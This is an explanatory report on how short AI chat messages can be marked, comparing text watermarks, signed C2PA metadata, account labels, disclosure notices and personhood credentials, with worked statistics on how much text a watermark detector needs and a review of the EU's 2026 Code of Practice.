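# Marking short AI-generated chat messages: what watermarks, signed metadata and disclosure can achieve

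## How AI text can be marked, and how short chat messages are

Marking AI-generated text means giving readers or their software a way to tell that an AI system produced it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required companies that offer AI systems on its market to mark what those systems generate. For text, several large providers are meeting this requirement with a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that software can detect with a secret key. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that detection works poorly on small samples. Chatbot messages are awkward to mark because many are short, and a message in a chat window has no file to hold a label.

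A parcel company might use the same model to answer customers and to write reports. In the help chat, the model tells a customer: "Your parcel left our Leeds depot this morning and should arrive tomorrow before noon. You can change the delivery address until 6 pm today." That message is about 30 tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model writes). Later the model writes a report of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, on the month's late deliveries, and the company circulates it as a PDF. A manager who wonders where the report came from can check the PDF for a signed record of its origin. The text is also long enough for a watermark test, if the manager can find someone with the key to run it. The customer's message has no file to carry a signed record, and 30 tokens give a watermark test very little evidence. The customer therefore has to rely on what the company says about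 whether a person or a model is answering.

### Tokens and sampling

Text watermarks act when a model picks its next token. Sebastian Raschka (2026) illustrates this step with the phrase "The capital of Germany is". Software turns the phrase into five numbers, one for each token. The model then computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Here "Berlin" would be drawn most of the time. The software adds the drawn token to the phrase and repeats the process, so a 30-token reply takes 30 draws.

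Anthropic gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". The next word will almost certainly not be "sugary", but "grey" and "overcast" would both do, and readers would hardly care which they got. Normally a random number decides between them, but a watermarking system computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Raschka explains that the key and the recent tokens produce a seed, the seed produces a score for each candidate token, and the sampling procedure leans towards candidates with favourable scores. Because the preceding words keep changing, the system might favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, so readers don't see a bias. Someone with the key can redo the computation at each position and count how often the text matches the result.

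Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. Nobody at the table would notice, but someone with a long enough record of the moves could later work out what the players had done. Even if the checker knew where in pi the players had started, two moves would match by luck once in 36 games, while a match over twenty moves would be hard to explain as luck.

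### Three ways to show where text came from

A text watermark helps show whether a particular model helped write a text. A positive result cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office that uses Claude only to tidy or translate its own draft could therefore end up with a marked press release. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key or no watermark. Because the watermark is in the words themselves, it survives copying and pasting and usually some light editing, but not a complete rewrite. Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram have no key and instead look for habits of style that AI models tend to share.

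Signed metadata is a short record of a file's origin, added and cryptographically signed by the program that creates the file. A checker can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed content since. The common standard is C2PA, which users see under the name Content Credentials. The check isn't statistical, so a file with one sentence is as easy to verify as a file with a thousand. However, the record is stored in the file and not in the words, so it can be lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that remove it. Anthropic offers a free public checker for its signed files, but its watermark detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers and to some business customers, so the parcel company's customer could not use the detector on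 a message of any length.

Interaction disclosure tells people that they are talking to an AI, for example in a line at the top of the chat or a sentence in the agent's greeting. It needs no detector and works for messages of any length, but it depends on the honesty of whoever runs the service and is lost when someone copies a message out of the conversation. It also does not show who wrote a particular message. An employee may send a customer a reply that a model drafted, and an automated agent may paste in a returns policy that the company's lawyers wrote. A watermark test on that policy should find nothing, even though the customer is talking to a machine.

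### Error rates and entropy

Of these three methods, only watermarking involves probability. A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text counts as marked. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked texts that it correctly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

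Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer by a technology publication, illustrates the trade-off between the two rates with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could be replaced without harm. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight agree with the key, whereas chance alone would produce about four. If each of the eight words in an unmarked paragraph has an even chance of agreeing, seven or more will agree 9 times in 256, so a detector that flagged every such paragraph would have a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. On a platform with a million unmarked messages of that length a day, it would wrongly flag about 35,000.

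Suppose each of the eight choices has a seven-in-eight chance of going the watermark's way. The same detector would then catch about 74% of marked paragraphs. Requiring all eight choices to match would cut false positives to 0.4%, but it would also cut the detection rate to 34%. No threshold gives both a low false positive rate and a high detection rate with only eight choices, but more choices would improve both at once. Real detectors score every token and use finer statistics than this.

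The number of useful choices depends on entropy, which measures in bits how much freedom the model has in choosing its words. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four has two. If one word has a 90% chance and the only alternative has 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. In general, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the candidate words, where *p* is each word's probability. A watermark has practically no choices to use where one word takes nearly all the probability, as "4" does after "2 + 2 =" or "Mathematica" does after "Principia" in a sentence about Newton's book.

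Customer-service replies contain many details that the model must not change. In the parcel message, the depot, the arrival time and the 6 pm deadline all come from the company's records. Even if the reply had as large a share of changeable words as Every's paragraph, only three or four of its two dozen words could change. With three such words, an unmarked message would match the key at all three by chance one time in eight. At the same ratio, the 1,500-word report would contain more than 200 changeable words. The ratio comes from a single illustrative paragraph and will differ for recipes and poems, but the gap between the two documents is too large for that to matter much.

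### How long chat messages are

How common such short messages are depends a great deal on whose messages one counts and on whether one looks at the mean or the median. A useful yardstick is 200 tokens, about 150 English words, which is the threshold for short text in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI content.

The older public collections of chatbot conversations consist mostly of short replies. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) published a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. The mean reply was 214.5 tokens long, but the typical reply was shorter. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured 10,000 replies from the same collection and found a median of 130 tokens. A single reply of 109,052 tokens raised that sample's mean by almost 11 tokens. The same paper found a median of 120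 tokens for WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who traded their logs for free access.

Newer collections contain longer replies. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links between 2023 and 2025. Replies averaged 1,115 tokens overall, 1,230 for ChatGPT and 576 for Claude. People presumably share conversations they are proud of or found useful, so this sample probably leans towards long answers. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by paying 1,058 participants to bring their own tasks to one of 20 models, including frontier models of early 2026. The median reply was 561 tokens, and the median user message was 13. Reply lengths varied greatly at every stage of the conversation, so some replies were still short.

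| Collection | Median reply (tokens) | Mean reply (tokens) | 90% of replies are no longer than | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 130 | 215 | 394 | Feng and colleagues; mean from Zheng and colleagues |
| WildChat | 120 | 520 | 771 | Feng and colleagues; mean from Yan and colleagues |
| ShareGPT (chats shared by ChatGPT users) | 292 | 348 | 922 | Feng and colleagues; mean from Yan and colleagues |
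| ShareChat | not given | 1,115 | not given | Yan and colleagues |
| ThoughtTrace | 561 | not given | not given | Jin and colleagues |

The research teams split text into tokens with different software, so small differences in the table mean little. In the WildChat row, the median of 120 tokens comes from a sample that Feng and colleagues measured, while the mean of 520 comes from a larger edition with 3.2 million conversations. Even if every reply in the sample were as long as its percentile bracket allows, the sample's mean would be about 518 tokens, so its actual mean must be far lower. Either the larger edition contains much longer replies or the token counts differ a lot, and in both cases the median may not describe WildChat as a whole.

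None of these sources reports the share of replies under 200 tokens, but their percentiles place it between 50% and 90% for both LMSYS-Chat-1M and the WildChat sample. Linear interpolation between those two percentiles gives 61% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 55% for WildChat. A log-normal curve, which often fits message lengths better, gives 69% and 64%. So roughly three in five replies in these older collections were under 200 tokens. In ShareGPT and ThoughtTrace the share was below half, since the medians are above 200. For a general-purpose assistant in 2026, the ThoughtTrace figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from recent models and does not depend on what users chose to publish.

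However, commercial traffic contains many short outputs. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace where developers rent access to models. In a sample sorted by task, most outputs in every category were at most 300 tokens long. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) also reports that most outputs were between 10 and 1,000 tokens. Many of these requests come from other software, and a person may never read the output, so the figures are at best a rough guide to the length of chat messages.

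This data also doesn't isolate the agents that answer customers inside a messaging app, where long replies look out of place. The closest available comparison is messages between people in such apps. In public WhatsApp groups used by Venezuelan refugees, *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020) found that a quarter of text messages had three words or fewer and three quarters had 16 or fewer. Only 5.1% went over 100 words, so at most that share reached the 150 words that correspond to 200 tokens. *WhatsApp, Doc?* (2018) reports a median of 136 characters and a mean of 582 in a different set of public groups, where a few very long posts again raised the average. Dating-app conversations had a median of 9.9 words per message in *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016). British tweets had a median of about nine words in *Quantifying Regional Differences in the Length of Twitter Messages*,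 although Twitter's old 140-character limit kept them short.

People in these samples mostly write messages of a dozen or so words, though the samples are old and messages in public groups may differ from those in private chats. Going by Every's example, if an agent wrote messages of that length, perhaps two words in each could carry a watermark.

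## Four views on how short AI messages should be marked

Almost no one in this debate expects a watermark to work in a dozen words, but people disagree about what to do instead. The EU Code would watermark text that is long enough and exempt the rest. Others would attach the mark to the message or the sender's account, where length doesn't matter, or tell people at the start of a conversation that they are talking to an AI. Critics think the drawbacks of marking short text outweigh the benefits, and a related proposal would let people prove that they are human.

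### Watermarking whatever is long enough

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires providers to add an invisible watermark to chat text longer than 200 tokens. It classes a chat message as free-form text, which has no file to carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, whereas a PDF needs both a watermark and a signed record. Texts under 200 tokens are exempt, so the parcel company's 30-token message needs no mark.

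The drafters have given two reasons for the exemption. In the Code's glossary they cite reliability, because in many cases a text under 200 tokens cannot hold a watermark that works even at a basic level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, gave a different reason to the news site Euractiv, saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The European Commission (2025) had raised the same worry when it published the first draft of the Code. The two reasons describe one trade-off. A provider can make a watermark easier to detect by influencing the model's word choices more strongly, but a short text has so few choices that leaving a clear pattern would mean using worse words.

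The signal is still weak just above the threshold, so the drafters would let providers limit the detector for free-form text to verified experts such as fact-checkers. OpenAI's own figures help to explain why. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

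If a fact-checker has 10,000 suspicious passages of that length and a quarter of them carry the mark, the detector flags 2,000 marked passages and 75 unmarked ones, so 96% of its flags are right. If a platform runs it on 10,000 random posts, of which only 100 carry the mark, it flags 80 marked posts and 99 unmarked ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. An expert who already has grounds for suspicion can therefore learn a lot from the detector, even though it would be a bad general filter. A negative result is weaker evidence, since OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

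The drafters also treat the weakness as temporary. They expect the 200-token threshold to fall as methods improve, and they let providers restrict access only until more reliable detectors exist. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to find the right detector, for example through a common interface that routes a query to the right company.

In the meantime, providers may keep a verbatim log of what their models write and look up disputed text there. A log could identify the parcel message, because its details make an accidental match unlikely, but not "You're welcome." Bontcheva and colleagues don't consider logging sufficient on its own. Providers that use it may log only the model's output, and they must limit how long they keep it and give users control over what is stored.

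By the end of July 2026, about 190 companies and organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. At least one of them, Anthropic, marks more than the Code asks. It watermarks all text from its supported models worldwide, not only replies of more than 200 tokens. Marking every reply is also simpler, because a model writes one token at a time and the length of its reply isn't fixed at the start. OpenAI planned a narrower rollout. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, and let businesses that build on its models opt in.

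Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of the watermarking technique in 2022 while working at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### Marking the message or the account

The main attraction of signed metadata is that a cryptographic signature either verifies or doesn't, whatever the message's length, and nobody has to choose a threshold. *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, urges the EU to encourage mature, widely deployed tools for showing where content came from. It argues that experts have already tested such tools at scale, and that sharing them keeps every company from building its own.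 C2PA fits this description well for images, since camera makers and photo editors already use it.

Signed metadata is hard to attach to chat messages. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that Anthropic uses C2PA for images but does not regard it as a working solution for text. A chat message's signature has to be kept outside the text, which in practice means in the messaging app.

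Another option is to mark the account. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed this for American social media in the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2018, which never became law. The bill would have required platforms to make their users disclose automated accounts that imitate people. If a messaging app had such a rule, a word like "automated" would appear next to the parcel company's name, and the customer would see it beside every message, however short. A platform that gives bots their own type of account could add the label itself, without relying on the company's honesty.

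*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, goes further and proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look it up. The parcel company's customer might learn which company runs the agent, which model it uses, whether anyone has certified it, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. The IDs are meant partly to help investigators work out whom to investigate after an incident, and to help people get a malfunctioning system shut down. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

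A watermark cannot identify the company responsible for a message, however long the message is. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user or organisation, so a customer who somehow got a positive result would learn only that Claude was probably involved. For a person with a complaint, the company's name is much more useful than the model's.

The same information creates a privacy problem. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with people who film abuses, raised this complaint about the second draft of the Code. The draft mentioned privacy concerns in its rules on some other kinds of marking but not in its rule on signed metadata. WITNESS did not think general data protection law would be enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record. The final Code partly meets this objection. In it, Bontcheva and colleagues advise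 providers to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the record unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. A label on a company's bot account reveals very little, but an identifier for every chat session could reveal much more, especially if several services could see the same identifier.

Account labels also work poorly when people and models share an account. If an employee and an AI agent take turns in the parcel company's help chat, the label "automated" is wrong for the employee's messages. The platform could label each message separately, but it would then depend on the company to report who wrote each one. An operator can also pass a bot off as a person by running it through an ordinary personal account, unless the platform notices.

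### Telling people at the start

Supporters of bot-disclosure laws see the main harm in a conversation as someone mistaking a machine for a person. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this case in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), named after a nineteenth-century British law that required someone to carry a red flag ahead of motor vehicles. Walsh proposed that autonomous systems should be hard to mistake for anything else and should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a similar rule in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). His examples included political bots in the 2016 US election and Jill Watson, an automated teaching assistant that students in an online Georgia Tech course had mistaken for a human.

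European lawmakers adopted this reasoning alongside the marking rules. The European Commission says the AI Act's transparency obligations are meant to address deception and manipulation. Its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) adds that users must be told when they are dealing with an interactive AI system such as a chatbot. The Act requires this disclosure no later than the first interaction.

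The argument depends largely on timing. A customer who thinks they are chatting with an employee may treat a casual assurance as a promise, or explain a private reason for missing a delivery. A notice at the top of the chat reaches the customer before either happens. A watermark test could only come afterwards, and someone else would have to run it. Proof that a model chose the words in one particular reply seems of little use to the customer compared with an early notice.

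However, a notice at the start of a chat can go out of date. If an employee takes over after ten messages, the customer needs a second notice, and then a third if the AI takes over again. Once the customer copies a reply into an email, the watermark is the only mark left, if the text is long enough to hold one.

Businesses may also have a reason not to disclose that their messages are AI-generated. Uuk's newsletter quotes a Politico article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI generated it. If the same is true of chat, companies that disclose will lose business to those that don't, so a voluntary norm would probably not last. Supporters of disclosure can use this to argue for making it compulsory. California has required disclosure since 2019 from anyone who passes a bot off as human to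 sell something or influence a vote.

### The case against marking chat text

John Gruber, a technology writer, argues angrily against text watermarks in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He says that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, so a system that lets a secret key influence the choice between them must sometimes pick a worse word. His argument depends on an unwatermarked model picking the best word, but chatbots already choose at random among plausible words, and Anthropic's key only replaces the source of the randomness.

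Google tested this method, which it calls SynthID-Text, on about 20 million Gemini responses. The thumbs-up share of all user ratings differed by 0.01% between responses with and without the watermark, and the thumbs-down share differed by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber objects that nobody clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. That is fair, although Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. The objection would be stronger for short messages. To make a mark detectable in 30 tokens, a provider would have to alter word choices much more than Google did, and Bontcheva accepts that quality would then suffer.

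Gruber also complains that people who use AI openly or for small jobs will leave the mark in their text, while those who want to deceive will run theirs through a tool that rewords it. The developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, expects suspicion to fall mostly on "ordinary and assistive users". Padolsey already runs a free website that rewrites AI-sounding text in plainer prose. The software engineer Sean Goedecke adds that a watermark will not catch people who get away with passing off AI text today, because readers suspicious enough to test for one could already have pasted the text into Pangram, the commercial AI detector.

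Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, worries about people who write in a second language. Bologa describes an analyst who spends a week on the research and the argument, then asks a model to make the English sound natural. The model may choose every word, so a test could flag the report even though the analyst did all the thinking. Such cases are probably common, since the British Council estimates that only about one in five English speakers grew up with the language. A Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students found that AI improved the writing of those with English as a second language more than that of native speakers. The same thing could happen in a help chat if an employee types an answer and lets a model tidy it. Bologa does not object to marks on cloned voices or fake photographs, which mislead people into believing that an event really took place.

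Even a correct result can do harm if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, predicts that people will make uninformed snap judgments about marked text. Many Claude users evidently expect this too. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many cancelled their subscriptions after the announcement, and that some feared others would credit the AI with all their work.

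The critics also object that only the provider can check for a watermark, but wider access would increase the false accusations they also worry about. If Anthropic opened its detector to everyone, the parcel company's customer could use it, but so could suspicious teachers and employers, most of whom would not know how to read a weak result on a short text. Limiting access to experts reduces wrong accusations but leaves ordinary readers unable to check messages themselves. The Code's drafters have accepted this trade-off for now. The critics are right, though, that the watermark has no direct use for a chat customer.

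Other critics doubt that regulators can hold companies to a meaningful standard. Two years before the rules took effect, Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, warned that watermarks might not be feasible or effective for some types of media. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that without shared tests, regulators cannot verify compliance, and a company can install a weak watermark and still claim to follow the policy. The Code only partly solves this problem. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no common benchmarks yet and that providers will at first rely on their own internal tests. Signatories do have to measure how accuracy changes with text length, so their records should at least show the weakness at chat length.

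Any marking scheme has the most trouble with senders who break the rules on purpose. A fraudster can use an open-weight model that adds no watermark to write thousands of variations of "Your parcel is held at customs. Pay the €2 fee here." The fraudster will certainly not add a label or a notice either. Even if honest companies marked every message they sent, the victim would be no safer unless people learned to distrust messages without a mark.

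### Proving that the sender is human

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a way for people to prove that they are human, which would make it less important for bots to disclose that they are bots. A trusted institution such as a government would check once that an applicant is a real person and would issue each person at most one credential. When a website or app asked for proof, the person's device would use cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. Services could not track the person by comparing their records of these checks.

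The proof is attached to the account, so it works for messages of any length. It also limits people who ignore the rules. A fraudster who wants 10,000 verified accounts on one service would need credentials from 10,000 people, but could evade a labelling law just by leaving out the labels.

But a credential is weak evidence about who wrote a particular message. It shows that a person stands behind an account, and that person can still paste in text from a chatbot or hand the account over to one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues see a use for this, because a person could openly vouch for an agent that acts on their behalf. A credential also moves the burden from the companies that run bots to everyone else. People who go without one because they have no papers or distrust the issuer could be treated as machines. And a credential protects the customer with the €2 message only if the phone network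 or messaging app asks senders for proof.

### Using several methods together

Most of these proposals are compatible, and the law already combines some of them. PPC Land explains that a system that generates images while talking to a person may have to both notify that person and mark the image. Bontcheva and colleagues hold that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability). Even IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, sees a benefit in the Code's detection tools, because fact-checkers could use them on images that have lost their metadata.

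The philosopher Daniel Dennett combined the approaches differently, pairing the concern behind the disclosure laws with a remedy closer to a watermark. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he compared AI systems that pass for human to forged banknotes and suggested a mark modelled on the hidden pattern that stops photocopiers from copying money.

The parcel company could use nearly everything at once. Its help chat could open with a notice, its account could carry a label, its model could watermark whatever it writes, and its PDF reports could hold a signed record. The methods would then cover different situations:

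| Situation | Watermark | Signed metadata | Account label or agent ID | Notice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-token reply in the help chat | Too little text | No file to hold it | Works if the platform shows it | Works |
| 400-token reply in the help chat | Some evidence, for experts | No file to hold it | Works if the platform shows it | Works |
| The same 400-token reply, pasted into an email | Some evidence, if nobody has rewritten it | No file to hold it | Lost | Lost |
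| 2,000-token report as a PDF | Strong evidence, for experts | Works unless someone strips it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Scam message from someone who ignores the rules | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless the platform detects the bot | Absent |

For short replies inside the conversation, readers learn that an AI wrote the message almost entirely from the notice and the account label. The watermark is useful mainly for longer text that people copy out of the chat. None of the methods in the table helps much against the scammer, which is the best reason to consider personhood credentials or stricter checks on accounts.

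Neither the drafters nor their critics would require a watermark in a 30-token reply, so they also agree more about short messages than the tone of their argument suggests. They disagree about replies of a few hundred tokens, which are common among current assistants, and about whether some other measure should cover exempt messages.

### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can help to settle:

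- How much text does a watermark need? If 50 tokens were enough, the drafters could drop most of their exemption. If 200 tokens are too few for ordinary customer-service prose, the critics are right about much more than short messages.
- Can a detector test many short messages together? A hundred replies from one account contain plenty of text, even though each is too short on its own. Pooling would also avoid the loss of quality, because no single reply would need a strong mark.
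- Can a signature stay with a chat message when someone forwards or copies it? Without that, signed metadata is a method for files, and its supporters have to rely on account labels and IDs in chat.
- Will model providers and messaging platforms carry the marks? Labels, signatures and agent IDs all need the app to display them, and a watermark needs someone with access to the detector.
- Whom does the legal duty reach? The answer may differ between the company that trains a model, the business that puts it in a help chat, the platform that delivers the messages and a fraudster abroad.
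- Does it help people to know that they are talking to an AI? The case for disclosure assumes that people notice the notice and change what they believe or do because of it.

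## How much text a watermark test needs

A watermark detector counts matches between a text and a secret key, so anyone can calculate in advance how much text it needs. The calculation is simplest for the green-list watermark, proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Google and Anthropic use methods that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged, but these also have trouble with short replies.

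### Counting green tokens

Just before the model writes a token, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, usually half. In the "hard" version, the model may write only green tokens. About half the tokens in unmarked text are green, so the chance that 16 unmarked tokens are all green is one in 65,536. The parcel message has 30 tokens, so the hard version could mark it easily.

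A hard red list would also be likely to make the message wrong. "Leeds" has an even chance of being on the list, and so do the arrival time and the deadline. If each of these details were one token, all three would be allowed only one time in eight. Otherwise the model would have to give the customer a wrong depot, time or deadline. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a hard list may forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

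Their "soft" version only makes green tokens more likely, by adding a constant δ to their scores before the software converts scores into probabilities. This multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by *e*^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two words are equally likely and the key puts them on different lists, the software now chooses the green one 88% of the time. If both are on the same list, the constant doesn't affect the choice. Averaged over the four possible colourings, the chosen word is green 69% of the time. That falls to 61% when one word has a 90% probability and the other 10%, and to 52% when the split is 99% and 1%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

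The tilt also changes what the model writes. In the 90-to-10 case, the likelier word's chance drops to 83%, averaged over all keys. A larger δ would make the mark easier to detect and lower that figure further.

To test a text of *T* tokens, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key, counts the green tokens *G* and computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

A text would contain about γ*T* green tokens by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of the count. So *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Under the normal approximation, flagging every text with *z* above 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and raising the threshold to 4.26 lowers the rate to 1 in 100,000.

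### From the green share to a length

Marked texts vary too. If a share *p* of marked tokens is green, the count averages *pT*, with a standard deviation of √(*Tp*(1 − *p*)), and some marked texts miss the threshold by bad luck. To catch 95% of them, the average must lie 1.64 of these standard deviations above the threshold. Solving for *T* gives the length needed:

*T* = [ (*a*√(γ(1 − γ)) + *b*√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − γ) ]²

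Here *a* is 2.33 or 4.26, depending on the false-positive rate, and *b* is 1.64. With γ = 0.5, *p* = 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the top of the fraction is 1.16 + 0.75, or about 1.92. Dividing by 0.2 gives 9.58, and squaring that gives 92 tokens.

| Share of marked tokens that are green | Tokens needed at 1% false positives | Tokens needed at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37 | 87 |
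| 70% | 92 | 208 |
| 60% | 388 | 863 |
| 55% | about 1,570 | about 3,480 |

Making the false-positive rate a thousand times lower only about doubles the length of text needed. The green share matters far more, because the length grows with the inverse square of *p* − γ. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the length.

The right row for a chat reply depends on how much freedom the model has. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured about 80% green tokens when a small model without chat training continued news articles with δ at 2. They also show a marked passage of only 36 tokens, made with a green list that held a quarter of the vocabulary. It had 28 green tokens, when chance would produce nine on average, and the odds against that are more than ten trillion to one. Short text can therefore carry a very clear mark, but few help desks would give a model enough freedom to write lines like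 "Good speech frequency and energy rate reduction", which appears in that passage.

Current chat models are usually more certain of their next word. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that one word has at least half the probability at more than 90% of positions when the open Llama and Mistral models do routine tasks. With δ at 2, a text reaches 70% green only if the model is, on average, about as uncertain of each token as it would be between two equally likely words. The 92-token figure therefore applies better to open-ended conversation than to an answer about a parcel.

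Forced words also dilute the count, because the detector scores every token and can't exclude those the model had no freedom to choose. If the eight replaceable words in Every's 55-word paragraph were toss-ups and everything else was forced, only 52% of the tokens would be green, and the formula would give a required length of about 9,000 tokens. OpenAI's detector reportedly catches 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens. It may use a better method, but a gap that large suggests that a model has much more choice of words in ordinary prose than in Every's paragraph.

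Repeated phrases add less evidence than their length suggests. If the key makes "Obama" green after "Barack", it does so every time, and text written by a person could be flagged as watermarked because it mentions Barack Obama ten times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once. For a help-desk reply that contains "your parcel" three times, *T* would then be slightly smaller than the number of tokens.

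### The count in a 30-token message

The normal curve is a rough guide at this length. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* reports that the *z*-score leads to more false positives than intended, and the effect is easy to see with 30 tokens. The curve predicts that 0.5% of unmarked messages will have 22 or more green tokens, but the exact binomial figure, the same as for 22 or more heads in 30 coin tosses, is 0.8%. These are the exact figures for three possible cut-offs:

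| Green tokens required, out of 30 | False-positive rate | Detection rate if 60% are green | If 70% are green | If 80% are green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.8% | 9% | 43% | 87% |
| 24 | 0.07% | 2% | 16% | 61% |
| 27 | 0.0004% | 0.03% | 1% | 12% |

At 70% green, a marked message has 21 green tokens on average, so even the lowest of these cut-offs misses more than half of marked messages. A cut-off of 27 wrongly flags only about four unmarked messages in a million, but it misses 99% of marked ones. Even at 80% green, an optimistic assumption for customer service, a cut-off of 27 misses seven in eight marked messages.

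### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

A green-list watermark raises the probability of some words above what the model assigned. Scott Aaronson's 2022 scheme avoids this. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson says that Claude's watermark is based on Google's SynthID, which is in turn based on his scheme. He gave many talks about the scheme but never published a paper on it.

In Aaronson's scheme, usually called the Gumbel method, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. If "grey" has a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7, the results are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software writes "overcast".

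Across all possible keys, "grey" is chosen exactly 60% of the time, because −ln(*u*)/*p* behaves like the waiting time on a clock that rings at random with rate *p*. The word with the largest *u*^(1/*p*) is the one whose clock rings first, and 60% of the time a clock with rate 0.6 rings before one with rate 0.4.

The detector recomputes *u* for each token in the text. In unmarked text, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in marked text they tend to be closer to 1 (*MirrorMark*, 2026). The effect is stronger for tokens the model was less likely to choose. In marked text, a token chosen with probability *p* has an average *u* of 1/(1 + *p*). This average is 0.8 for one of four equally likely tokens and 0.67 for one of two. It falls to 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, for a token the model was certain to write.

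The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, because the key makes certain sequences of tokens more likely whatever the prompt was. It can therefore test a chat reply that may have been copied without the question. However, the method always picks the same token for the same prompt and key, so a customer who asks for another version of a reply could get the same one again.

SynthID-Text keeps more variety by holding a knockout tournament for each token. Dathathri and colleagues describe an example with three rounds:

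1. The software hashes the previous four tokens together with the key to produce a seed.
2. Three functions use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary three scores, each 0 or 1.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times, and pairs them at random.
4. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score goes through, and ties are broken at random.
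5. The second score decides the next round and the third score decides the final. The winner becomes the next token.

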